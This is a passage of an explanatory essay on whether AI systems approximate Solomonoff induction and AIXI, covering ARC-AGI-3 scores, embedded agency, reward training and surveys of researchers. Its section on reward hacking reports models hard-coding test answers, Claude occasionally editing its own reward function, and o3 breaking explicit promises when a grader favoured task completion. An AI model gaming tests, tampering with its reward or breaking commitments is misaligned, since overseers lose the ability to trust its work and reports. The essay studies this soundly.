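Some defenders say that the reasoner would start with a much better prior than titotal allows. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein needed it, and Einstein's equation is short for a reasoner that already knows that geometry. The equation is slow to solve, but the universal prior penalizes a program's length, not its running time. This may well narrow the gap between Einstein's theory and Newton's, but constant acceleration is still shorter than either. The prior also applies to the whole program that prints the pixels, including its description of the camera, the apple and the light. Adding a law of physics makes that program shorter only if the law shortens the rest by more than its own length, and for three frames, constant acceleration shortens the rest as much as a deeper law could.

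A better reply relies on the existence of the apple and the webcam rather than on the apple's motion. A purely Newtonian world would have no stable atoms, so it would contain no apples and nobody to build a webcam. A reasoner that considered only worlds where somebody could have taken the picture might therefore favour something like the real laws. titotal also answers this reply, pointing out that the post's two example pictures, of an apple and of grass, come from computer animations whose code contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. The defenders can respond that somebody, in some world, still had to write the animation software. Their argument is coherent, but it requires the reasoner to work out which possible laws lead to chemistry and life, an enormous calculation.

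Other defenders argue from the image format. An uncompressed frame is a list of numbers that nearly repeats every three entries and again after every row, so a reasoner could guess that it describes a grid with three channels. It could then describe the shading in fewer bits by treating the grid as a view of solid objects under a lamp than by treating it as a flat pattern of patches. Lenses produce coloured fringes at the edges, which would suggest that the three channels record the same thing bending by different amounts. Some defenders hope that the reasoner could get from there to the theory of light, and then to relativity.

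The first steps seem plausible for a reasoner with plenty of time. The later ones don't, because a webcam reduces the whole spectrum to three totals per pixel and loses the fine lines from which physicists learned about atoms. In most video files, compression also hides the grid. A strong reasoner could probably learn a good deal about geometry and a little about optics from a few frames. It would have no reason to prefer general relativity to constant acceleration from them, so Yudkowsky's sentence is true only if "under consideration" means the reasoner has thought of the theory.

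### Limits from data and limits from computation

The limit in the pixel arithmetic comes from the data, so no amount of thinking can remove it. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has done AI research at Amazon and Google Brain, gives a simpler example. If someone has three siblings and says only that the first is male and the second female, no intelligence can work out the sex of the third. The essay calls everything that follows from a given set of data the "maximum inference".

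A real reasoner may fall far short of the maximum because it can't do the computation. An encrypted letter is an extreme case. Decrypting it with almost any wrong key produces gibberish, so a few dozen characters are enough, in principle, to identify the right key. But if the key has 128 bits, a computer that tries 10¹⁸ keys per second needs about 10¹³ years to try them all. The ideal reasoner could read the letter immediately because its definition ignores computing time.

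The essay's main argument is about this second limit. Its author grants that three frames might contain enough information to discover gravity, but doubts that any superintelligence could do it without prior knowledge, because inference takes steps and a reasoner can skip steps only by reusing knowledge it already has. The author also considers a superintelligence with no knowledge of the world mathematically impossible, which seems too strong. Levin search starts with no knowledge and eventually finds any solution it can check, so the obstacle is time. The author admits that the argument doesn't establish how many steps a discovery needs.

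### Children and language models

Today's systems look like the opposite of Yudkowsky's reasoner. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens. By common estimates, a child hears between 2 and 7 million words a year, or at most 84 million by the age of twelve. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so the model trained on roughly 300,000 times as many words as the child heard.

The ratio exaggerates the difference in learning ability. The model learns dozens of languages, programming and most of the world's textbook knowledge, which no child does. Children also learn from what they see and touch. At 17 bits per token, the model's data come to about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, which the webcam above would produce in 29 days. But most of the webcam's bits are redundant or noise, and children born blind learn to talk from ordinary amounts of speech, so children do seem to get far more out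 of each word than the model does.

### Unfamiliar games

A fairer test gives people and machines the same unfamiliar task and measures how much experience each needs. The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, released such a test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of small puzzle games on a 64 × 64 grid, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. *Schema* (2026), which presents a system that learns the games by writing programs, reports 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for official testing and 55 private ones for a competition.

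The paper that introduces the test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), measures learning by the number of actions a player takes on first meeting a game, including those spent on exploring. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI system completes it in a actions, the level's score is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a maximum of 115%. With a baseline of 10 actions, a system that takes 12 gets 69%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Thinking between actions costs nothing, so the test measures how much data a player needs and ignores how much computation it spends on them.

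Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply during 2026. When it launched in March, the best of the leading models scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In the following months GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, according to Alberto's newsletter *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, the latter according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI launched a successor in November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

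The earliest scores aren't exactly comparable with the later ones because the baseline changed. According to The Decoder, the baseline at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players, but ARC Prize now uses the median among the people who completed the level. If the median player needs twice as many actions as the second-best, the change can at most quadruple a score, so it explains little of the rise.

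The test conditions matter much more. A harness is the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game afresh at each move. OpenAI reran the public games with a harness that kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it. ARC Prize later tested Astra on the semi-private games with both its own Standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model chooses to write, and a "Provider Adapter" that uses OpenAI's memory features.

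| Model and reasoning setting | Games | Standard conditions | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | Semi-private | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | Semi-private | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, none | Semi-private | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that they come from different harnesses. The like-for-like rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet still considers general memory settings fair if the developer didn't make them for the test and offers them to everyone.

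In the last row of the table, reasoning is switched off, so there is presumably little private reasoning to keep, yet the score still rises from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain must come from better access to earlier events in the game. Much of what looked like slow learning in these models was forgetting, whereas the ideal reasoner never forgets an observation.

With the memory features and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had recruited about 500 members of the public to set that baseline. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% is well above ordinary human performance. Astra's reasoning is expensive, however. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted.

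ARC Prize also reports that Astra writes down the rules of a game in its own compact notation, then plans with them. In a separate setup where it could run code, Astra played a maze game with guards. It wrote one program for finding paths, added others for fights and moving patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. This resembles Solomonoff's idea of explaining data with a short program. But Astra seems to build up one working model and repair it when it fails, and nothing in ARC Prize's account suggests that it keeps a weighted list of alternatives.

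It is uncertain how new the games were to the models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, though nobody has shown that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. It stated the hidden rules of one game before making a move, because the game used common mechanics. Opus 5 did worse than the older model on another game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came later still. ARC Prize also stresses that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world.

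### A slow learner or a good prior?

Astra needed more than 10 trillion tokens of pretraining text before it could beat people at a puzzle game. If that pretraining counts as preparation rather than as part of the learning, Astra learns new games from less experience than people do.

Bayes' rule supports the second way of counting, because the posterior after one set of data is the prior for the next. Suppose the right rule for a game starts with a weight of 2⁻⁴⁰. By the regret bound, a mixture may lose up to 40 bits more than that rule before it predicts well. If earlier experience has raised the weight to 2⁻¹⁰, the mixture can lose at most 10 bits more than the rule during the game. The learner incurred the other 30 bits of loss during that earlier experience, which also helps it in every later game with similar rules. Amortised inference similarly does computation in advance so that each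 later inference needs less.

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* treats evolution in the same way. If a network's random starting weights happened, by a very unlikely chance, to equal those of a trained one, all its knowledge would count as inductive bias, so the line between what a learner starts with and what it learns is partly a matter of convention. Humans inherit a facility for faces and language that took natural selection countless generations to produce, while language models start with very little and have to learn nearly everything in training.

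What children inherit from evolution explains some of the difference between them and the models, but not all of it. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than 250 times as many weights as the genome has bits. Yet with whatever evolution gave them, children learn a language from fewer than 100 million words. Current pretraining does produce a good prior, but it needs a very large amount of data to do so, and the human example suggests that a good prior can be acquired with much less.

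The prior's usefulness also depends on what it covers. If pretraining works by supplying a prior, models should learn quickly in situations that resemble their training data and slowly elsewhere, which is the pattern Ning found on Witness. A falling apple resembles the training data. A current model that sees three frames of one can name gravity and write down Einstein's equation because its training text includes the results of Cavendish's experiment and of the eclipse photographs that showed starlight bending near the Sun. For a law that no experiment has yet tested, the model would be as short of evidence as the reasoner with the webcam.

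## Do AI agents choose actions as the ideal agent would?

The reasoner with the webcam can only watch the apple fall, but AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, can also act. It could drop a second apple or turn the camera, so its theory has to specify which action is best.

### AIXI's equation

At each step AIXI takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a numerical reward r. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write the rule for choosing the action at step t, looking m steps ahead, as

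$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}\big[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m}\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:t+m})\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. Each program q runs on the universal computer U, takes the agent's actions as input, and prints observations and rewards. The last sum adds up the weights of the programs that reproduce everything the agent has experienced so far and then print one particular future. As in Solomonoff induction, a program's weight halves with every added bit. The square bracket is the total reward in that future. The other sums average over possible futures, and each "max" picks the best action at its step. Because the sums and maxima alternate, a later action can depend on what the agent has observed by then.

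Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons and only two programs fit its history. In a 6-bit program, the left button always gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. In an 8-bit program, left gives 1 and right gives 3. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so its probability is 0.8. If the agent looks one step ahead, it presses left, because the expected reward is 1 for left and only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for right. If it looks five steps ahead, it tries right first. If right gives 3, the agent keeps pressing it and collects 15. Otherwise it switches to left and collects 4. The expected total is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2, compared with 5 for pressing left every time. AIXI needs no separate rule for experimenting, because it experiments whenever the expected gain from the information exceeds the reward it gives up.

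### A version that runs

Veness and colleagues replaced both halves of the equation with methods a computer can run. They used context-tree weighting with up to 96 bits of history for prediction. Planning takes a lot of computation even with a simple predictor. In a maze with 4 actions and 16 possible observations, looking eight steps ahead means considering 64⁸, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, branches. Their agent instead simulated a few hundred or a few thousand random futures in its learned model before most moves, and used more of the simulations for actions that had turned out well so far.

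The agent faced nine small tasks without being told the rules. In one, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Finding the gold earns 10 points and finding the tiger loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and reveals the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After one report, opening the door opposite the reported tiger gives an average of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points, but after two reports that agree, it gives about +6.7. A player who waits until one side leads by two reports averages about 1.08 points per step. After learning a model from 25,000 steps of experience, the agent averaged 1.12 over 5,000 test steps, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

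In a harder variant, where the agent had to sit down to listen and stand up to open a door, the full planner averaged a reward of 3.97 per step. A simpler planner averaged −0.97 using the same learned model, but it compared first moves by assuming that random moves would follow. The agent came close to the best possible play on eight of the nine tasks. On the ninth, a version of Pac-Man in which it couldn't see the maze, it learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts when a power pill made that worthwhile.

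The agent learned slowly, taking five million steps of experience to reach near-optimal play in a poker game with a three-card deck. Veness and colleagues add that it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. They also found that the full Bayesian treatment of exploration required too much computation, so they made the agent take random actions early on. This rule of thumb replaced much of the deliberate experimentation in the two-button example.

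### An agent outside its world

In AIXI's equation, every program receives the agent's actions as input, so no program has to compute the agent's choices. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic". They exist outside their environment, exchange only actions and observations with it, and have to be larger than it is. A real AI agent is inside the world it acts on and much smaller than that world, and its actions can alter or destroy the hardware it runs on.

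Suppose a robot controlled by AIXI could drop an anvil on its own computer. AIXI can consider programs that output zero reward forever afterward, but in all of them it keeps choosing actions. It also can't learn by trying that the anvil would destroy it, because it would no longer exist to update its beliefs. AIXI can't consider a world that contains a second AIXI either, because its hypotheses are programs and no program can compute AIXI.

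In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) prove formal versions of such complaints. They focus on Joint AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its observations. This includes the agent's behaviour in its model of the world, but doesn't fully solve the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that Joint AIXI fails to learn some sequences chosen by an adversary, and that its interaction with an ordinary environment may fall outside the hypotheses it considers.

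Some researchers who work on AIXI think critics exaggerate these flaws. They say nobody has convincingly argued that a practical approximation would drop the anvil, and they point to a "reflective" version of AIXI that can represent other agents as powerful as itself. The worry about the anvil seems smaller for language models, at least. A language model predicts transcripts that include its own earlier outputs, which makes it more like Joint AIXI than AIXI, and its training text describes plenty of broken computers. It can therefore predict that deleting its own files would stop it, without having to try. The theory of the ideal agent has a serious gap in how it treats embeddedness, but this doesn't show that agents built in other ways have the same gap.

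### Reward as a training signal

Reinforcement learning uses reward quite differently. In its simplest form, after a network with weights θ produces an output y and earns a reward r, training changes the weights by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

where π_θ(y) is the probability the network gave to y and η is the step size. The reward only scales the change, so a reward of 2 makes the output more probable by about twice as large a step as a reward of 1. If the developers stop computing rewards when training ends, the network behaves as it did before. AIXI would behave differently, since everything it does depends on the rewards it expects.

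The AI researcher Alex Turner based an argument on this difference in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. If developers reward a robot for picking up trash, he argues, training strengthens whatever computations led to the reward, such as recognizing trash, moving towards it and putting it away. This produces a robot that picks up trash, but nothing in the procedure requires the robot to care about the reward. Turner concluded that agents trained this way won't come to value reward primarily and for its own sake, and that a reward function shouldn't be read as a description of what the trained agent wants.

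One experiment fits his account. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always on the right during training, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. An agent that sought reward would have gone for the coin wherever it was.

Turner has since acknowledged that language models complicate this argument. He had reasoned that a network can't start out seeking reward because it has no concept of reward yet. But a language model learns about reinforcement learning during pretraining, so later reinforcement learning can strengthen computations that already involve the concept of reward. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously from training.

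### What reward hacking shows

Reward hacking has become common in frontier models, and people often cite it against Turner. The term covers both finding an unintended way to pass a task, such as writing the expected test answers into the code instead of solving the problem, and pursuing the reward signal itself, such as by overwriting a stored score. Nearly all reported cases are of the first kind. In an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead Claude step by step towards changing its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

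An agent can game a task without any interest in reward. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), which studies shortcuts on science benchmarks, conjectures but doesn't show that training that rewards only the final answer causes them. Under such a reward, guessing an answer and then checking that it fits is always better than giving up, and a lucky search gets the same reward as a derivation. Training would then strengthen the habit of guessing, just as it strengthens trash-collecting in Turner's example.

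Other evidence suggests that some models do take their evaluator into account. In the coding environment examined in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), the only models that hack openly are those that also show measurable knowledge of how their evaluator works when tested directly. This correlation can't show that the knowledge causes the hacking.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested the causal question at Apollo Research and OpenAI. They further trained copies of a model on two sets of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task. They then put the copies in a situation where finishing a coding task meant breaking an explicit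 promise. If the grader's preferences don't affect a model's choices, the model should not choose what the grader rewards in both cases.

They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
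| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the columns grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On 14 coding evaluations, the late version also followed the grader's supposed style preferences more than the early version did, while sensitivity to other people's preferences changed comparatively little. For the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader was 33 points for the ordinary version and 86 points for a version trained to hack its rewards.

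These results count against a broad reading of Turner's argument, that reward can only instil habits that make no reference to reward. The late version of o3 adjusted its behaviour to what it had learned about the grader, even when that meant leaving the task unfinished. But Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking broadly, so their measure can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else. The honesty test also gave the models no way to take control of the reward signal. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may seek reward in some contexts and not others. AIXI seeks reward by definition, whereas o3's tendency to do so developed during training and might have been different with other tasks or graders.

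### Reward training as a Bayesian update

A closer formal link to Bayes' rule appears when developers add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the pretrained model gives to an answer y. Training then maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the best possible model is

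$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes β ln Z − β D_KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is a constant and the second is zero only when π equals π*. The solution has the form of Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and e^(r/β) as the likelihood.

Suppose the pretrained model gives one answer a probability of 0.10 and another 0.90, and only the first earns a reward of 1. With β = 0.5, the reward multiplies the first answer's odds by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability to about 0.45. The objective is then 0.25, compared with 0.10 for leaving the model unchanged and −0.15 for always giving the first answer. With β = 2 the probability rises only to 0.15, and with β = 0.1 it exceeds 0.999.

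Without the penalty, training pushes all the probability onto the answers with the highest reward, and Korbak and colleagues report that models trained this way lose fluency and variety. A small penalty keeps the pretrained model's proportions among those answers. If the pretrained model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02, and all other answers are wrong, their probabilities after training approach 0.8 and 0.2 as the penalty's weight, β, shrinks toward zero. Conditioning the pretrained model on "the answer is correct" gives exactly 0.8 and 0.2.

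But this update changes the probabilities of outputs, and its "evidence" is a preference. In the coin example, three heads were a reason to believe that the coin had two heads. If graders like flattery, the same formula makes a flattering answer more probable, whether or not it is true. The mathematics therefore doesn't make the trained model a better judge of what is true.

Real training also only approximates the optimum. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view doesn't yet explain some experimental regularities, such as how reward grows with distance from the pretrained model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that an explicit penalty on this distance often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. At the same distance, a model trained with the penalty gets more reward from the imperfect grader but does no better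 at what the developers wanted.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for whole trajectories, the sequences of steps an agent goes through. In the proof, the agent's distribution matches the posterior exactly, which isn't generally possible when the world involves luck. Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 0.5 or gamble on a 10% chance of 1, and the pretrained model picks each half the time. With β = 0.1, the posterior consists almost entirely of winning gambles, so an agent that copied its choices would gamble 94% of the time but still win only one gamble in ten. If the agent can change only its own choices, the best policy under the same penalty gambles about 2% of the time. The problem doesn't arise when a language model answers a question, because the model produces the whole output itself.

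### How consistent are the models' choices?

AIXI derives every choice from one set of probabilities and one quantity to maximize. Even without knowing how a language model works inside, researchers can test whether it chooses as if it did the same.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a utility function, a number for each outcome such that the model prefers the outcome with the higher number. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, many times over, with the options in both orders. To allow for inconsistent answers, they gave each outcome x an average utility μ and a variance σ², and fitted

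$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If the difference between two averages equals the square root in the denominator, for example, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

More capable models fitted this formula better. One check was how often a model preferred x to y and y to z, but z to x. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also asked about gambles. An ideal agent values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, and larger models came closer to this. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

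This much consistency is surprising in systems that nobody gave a utility function. But the method removes some of the inconsistency from the results. If a model always picks the option labelled A, it contradicts itself when the options are swapped, yet averaging over both orders makes it look indifferent. The answers are also statements about hypothetical outcomes, and in the open questions, where the models had more freedom, they failed to choose the outcome they supposedly preferred most in up to 40% of cases.

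One of the study's findings suggests that models depart from the ideal. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, its choices followed a hyperbolic curve, and this kind of curve fitted larger models better. On such a curve, for example, money n months away might be worth 1/(1 + 0.1n) of its face value. Someone with these preferences takes $1,000 now over $1,500 in six months, but prefers the $1,500 if both payments are a year further off. They would therefore change their mind as the year passed, whereas someone who discounted at a constant rate would not.

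Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the variation between runs that such averages leave out. They ran the same model on the same problem at least 30 times and split its error into bias (the error of its average behaviour) and variance (the spread around that average). They define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose a programming task has five tests and a model's code fails the same one every time. All of its error is bias, so its incoherence is 0%. Another model passes each test at random in 80% of runs. It fails as many tests on average, but its bias is 0.2² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.16, so its incoherence is 0.16 / 0.20 = 80%.

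Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. This wasn't only because harder problems take longer. When the researchers compared runs on the same question, the longer runs were substantially more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

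Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were, if anything, less coherent, though the researchers call that trend noisy. The way incoherence is measured may explain part of that trend. If a model passes every test with the same probability p, its incoherence equals p, so improving from 80% to 95% raises its measured incoherence. This can't explain the results on easy questions, where larger models were more coherent, or the results on longer reasoning, where accuracy was equal.

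In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small Transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to that point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, meaning they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Averaging several answers to the same question reduces variance, but an agent acting in the world usually can't undo its first attempt and try again.

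The two studies are compatible, because a model can have stable average preferences and still carry out long tasks erratically. AIXI with a fixed tie-breaking rule would always take the same action given the same history, so all its errors would be bias. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks rewarded what the researchers wanted, and they expect bias to dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. The late version of o3 may be such a case, since it broke its promise in 87% of runs when it had learned that the grader would approve.

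## What do AI researchers think of the picture?

Nobody seems to have surveyed AI researchers about the Bayesian picture, including whether they regard Solomonoff induction as a standard of reasoning, a description of neural networks or a guide to future systems. The evidence consists of individuals' stated views and a few polls about when machines will match people, which methods might get them there and how dangerous the result could be.

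### The nearest surveys

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes the poll that came closest to asking researchers about the Bayesian picture. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom wrote to about 550 people and got 170 replies. They asked which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose any number of 17 options.

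| Option | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Large-scale datasets | 35.5% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |
| Bayesian nets | 2.6% |

About 35 people apparently thought that algorithmic complexity theory, the field Solomonoff and Kolmogorov founded, could help. Some of them may have misread the name as meaning the study of how long algorithms take to run. Bayesian nets are a particular technique for drawing and calculating how chosen variables depend on one another, so someone who believes that every good reasoner follows Bayes' rule could easily leave the box for Bayesian nets empty.

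The answers also look careless. About 30 people ticked "no method will ever contribute", yet only two said there would never be even a 10% chance of such a machine. Müller and Bostrom call the list of methods an eclectic mix and attach little significance to the options. The sample also leaned towards enthusiasts. People who had attended conferences on general AI sent 72 replies, while only 29 came from a list of the hundred most cited authors in the field. According to the raw results on the website of PT-AI, a conference on the philosophy of AI, 107 respondents were computer scientists and 20 were philosophers.

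The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, conducted a more recent survey for its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). It had 475 respondents, two thirds of them in academia and about a fifth of them students. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% said scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI).

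That figure has little bearing on whether deep learning approximates an ideal reasoner, though people sometimes cite it as evidence against the idea. One researcher might answer "unlikely" because she thinks Solomonoff induction is the right ideal but gradient descent is a poor way to approximate it. Another might give the same answer because he thinks intelligence isn't a matter of prediction at all. A third could reject the Bayesian picture entirely and still expect scaling to work. The survey also closed before most of the systems described above existed, so it can't show what researchers think of current methods.

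Two other questions in the survey are a little more relevant to the Bayesian picture. Slightly more than half of the respondents chose to answer the questions on reasoning, and 61.8% of those thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work on explicit symbols and rules, as logic and computer programs do. A supporter of the Bayesian picture could have answered either way, because although Solomonoff's hypotheses are programs, a network can learn to carry out a program without containing any written symbols, as the one that learned modular addition did.

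The other question was whether embodiment, or having a body, is important for the future of AI research. The report's chapter on robotics argues that a system that only observes text or video can't learn how to act in the world. This conflicts with treating a passive predictor as the model of intelligence, though not with AIXI, which acts. Three quarters of those who answered the chapter's questions agreed that embodiment is important, but only 31% of the respondents answered them, and AAAI warns that they selected themselves.

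### Advocates at the laboratories

Hutter has made the strongest case for treating the picture as a standard. He thinks early AI went wrong by building on deductive logic, and that when this failed, the field settled for practical but limited algorithms instead of fixing its foundations. Legg's definition of intelligence, which gives AIXI the top score, is part of the same programme. Both men have since worked at Google DeepMind, which lists *Learning Universal Predictors* among its publications. In the paper's abstract, Grau-Moya, Hutter and colleagues call Solomonoff induction the most powerful universal predictor and ask how much of it they can train into a network.

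Their experiment supports the claim about standards but gives little support to the claim about description. They would have had less reason to train networks on the outputs of random programs if they had thought that ordinary training already produced Solomonoff induction. Legg's work with Ortega comes closer to a description, since it explains why a network with memory, trained to predict well across many tasks, should end up close to a Bayesian mixture over those tasks. Genewein, another of the DeepMind authors, goes further and counts large language models among the most practical approximations to Solomonoff induction so far.

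Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, reached a similar view through compression and presented it in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* reports that he chose the subject partly because he couldn't discuss much of OpenAI's current research. He had been thinking about the subject since 2016, according to the transcript in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*.

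His question was why predicting unlabelled data should help with some other task. Suppose X is a large file of unlabelled data and Y is a file for the task one cares about. Write C(X) for the length of X after compression, and C(XY) for the length when a program compresses both files together. A good compressor uses patterns in X to shorten Y, and the saving measures what the files have in common:

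$$\text{shared structure} = C(X) + C(Y) - C(XY)$$

If X compresses to 10 million bits, Y to 1 million, and the two together to 10.4 million, they share 600,000 bits of structure. Someone who already has X needs only 400,000 more bits to reconstruct Y.

The best possible compressor replaces each file with the shortest program that prints it. As with the regret guarantee, another compressor can beat it by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of that compressor's decompression software.

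No computer can find these shortest programs in general, but Sutskever sees a resemblance to training. Neural networks can carry out small programs, and gradient descent searches among these programs. Larger networks can carry out more programs, so he thinks they come closer to the ideal compressor. He says one can see this resemblance "if you squint hard enough" and admits that the theory still needs a lot of hand-waving.

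He also conceded that much of what GPT models do can be explained without Kolmogorov complexity. For example, a model that has learned which words tend to follow which on the internet will continue a repeated pattern. He therefore pointed to a 2020 experiment with images, in which OpenAI trained Transformers to predict each pixel from the earlier ones. The better a model predicted pixels, the better a simple classifier could recognize objects from the model's internal numbers. The approach reached 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and came close to the best comparable methods on ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs. The result shows that prediction can teach a network things useful for other tasks, but most theories of deep learning would lead one to expect that.

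*Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?* recounts another difficulty, raised by a listener, that the order of the data doesn't matter in Kolmogorov's theory but does matter when people train networks. The objection that local search may never reach the best program, as with parity problems, also applies here.

Sutskever's ideal also leaves out the Bayesian part of the picture, because it uses a single program instead of a posterior over programs. This makes little difference to compression. If the only programs that fit some data have 100 and 101 bits, the mixture of the two saves just 0.58 bits compared with the shorter program alone. But it can matter a great deal for prediction, as it did for the predictor that kept only the two-headed coin hypothesis.

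The same step from many programs to one occurs in a video that OpenAI released in 2025 about training GPT-4.5. According to *Language Models and Multiverse* (2025), Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, asked the researcher Daniel Selsam why this kind of learning works. Selsam answered "compression" and added that the ideal intelligence is Solomonoff induction. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* transcribes more of the passage, in which the speaker describes a reasoner that imagines every possible universe, considers the simple ones more likely and is "fully Bayesian". He then says that one can approximate this reasoner by finding the shortest program that computes everything seen so far, and that this is one way to think about pretraining.

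Selsam endorses the ideal as a standard more plainly than anyone else who helped build a frontier model, but he hedges when using it as a description. His remark reflects one employee's way of thinking, offered in conversation, and doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI used the theory to choose an architecture or a dataset.

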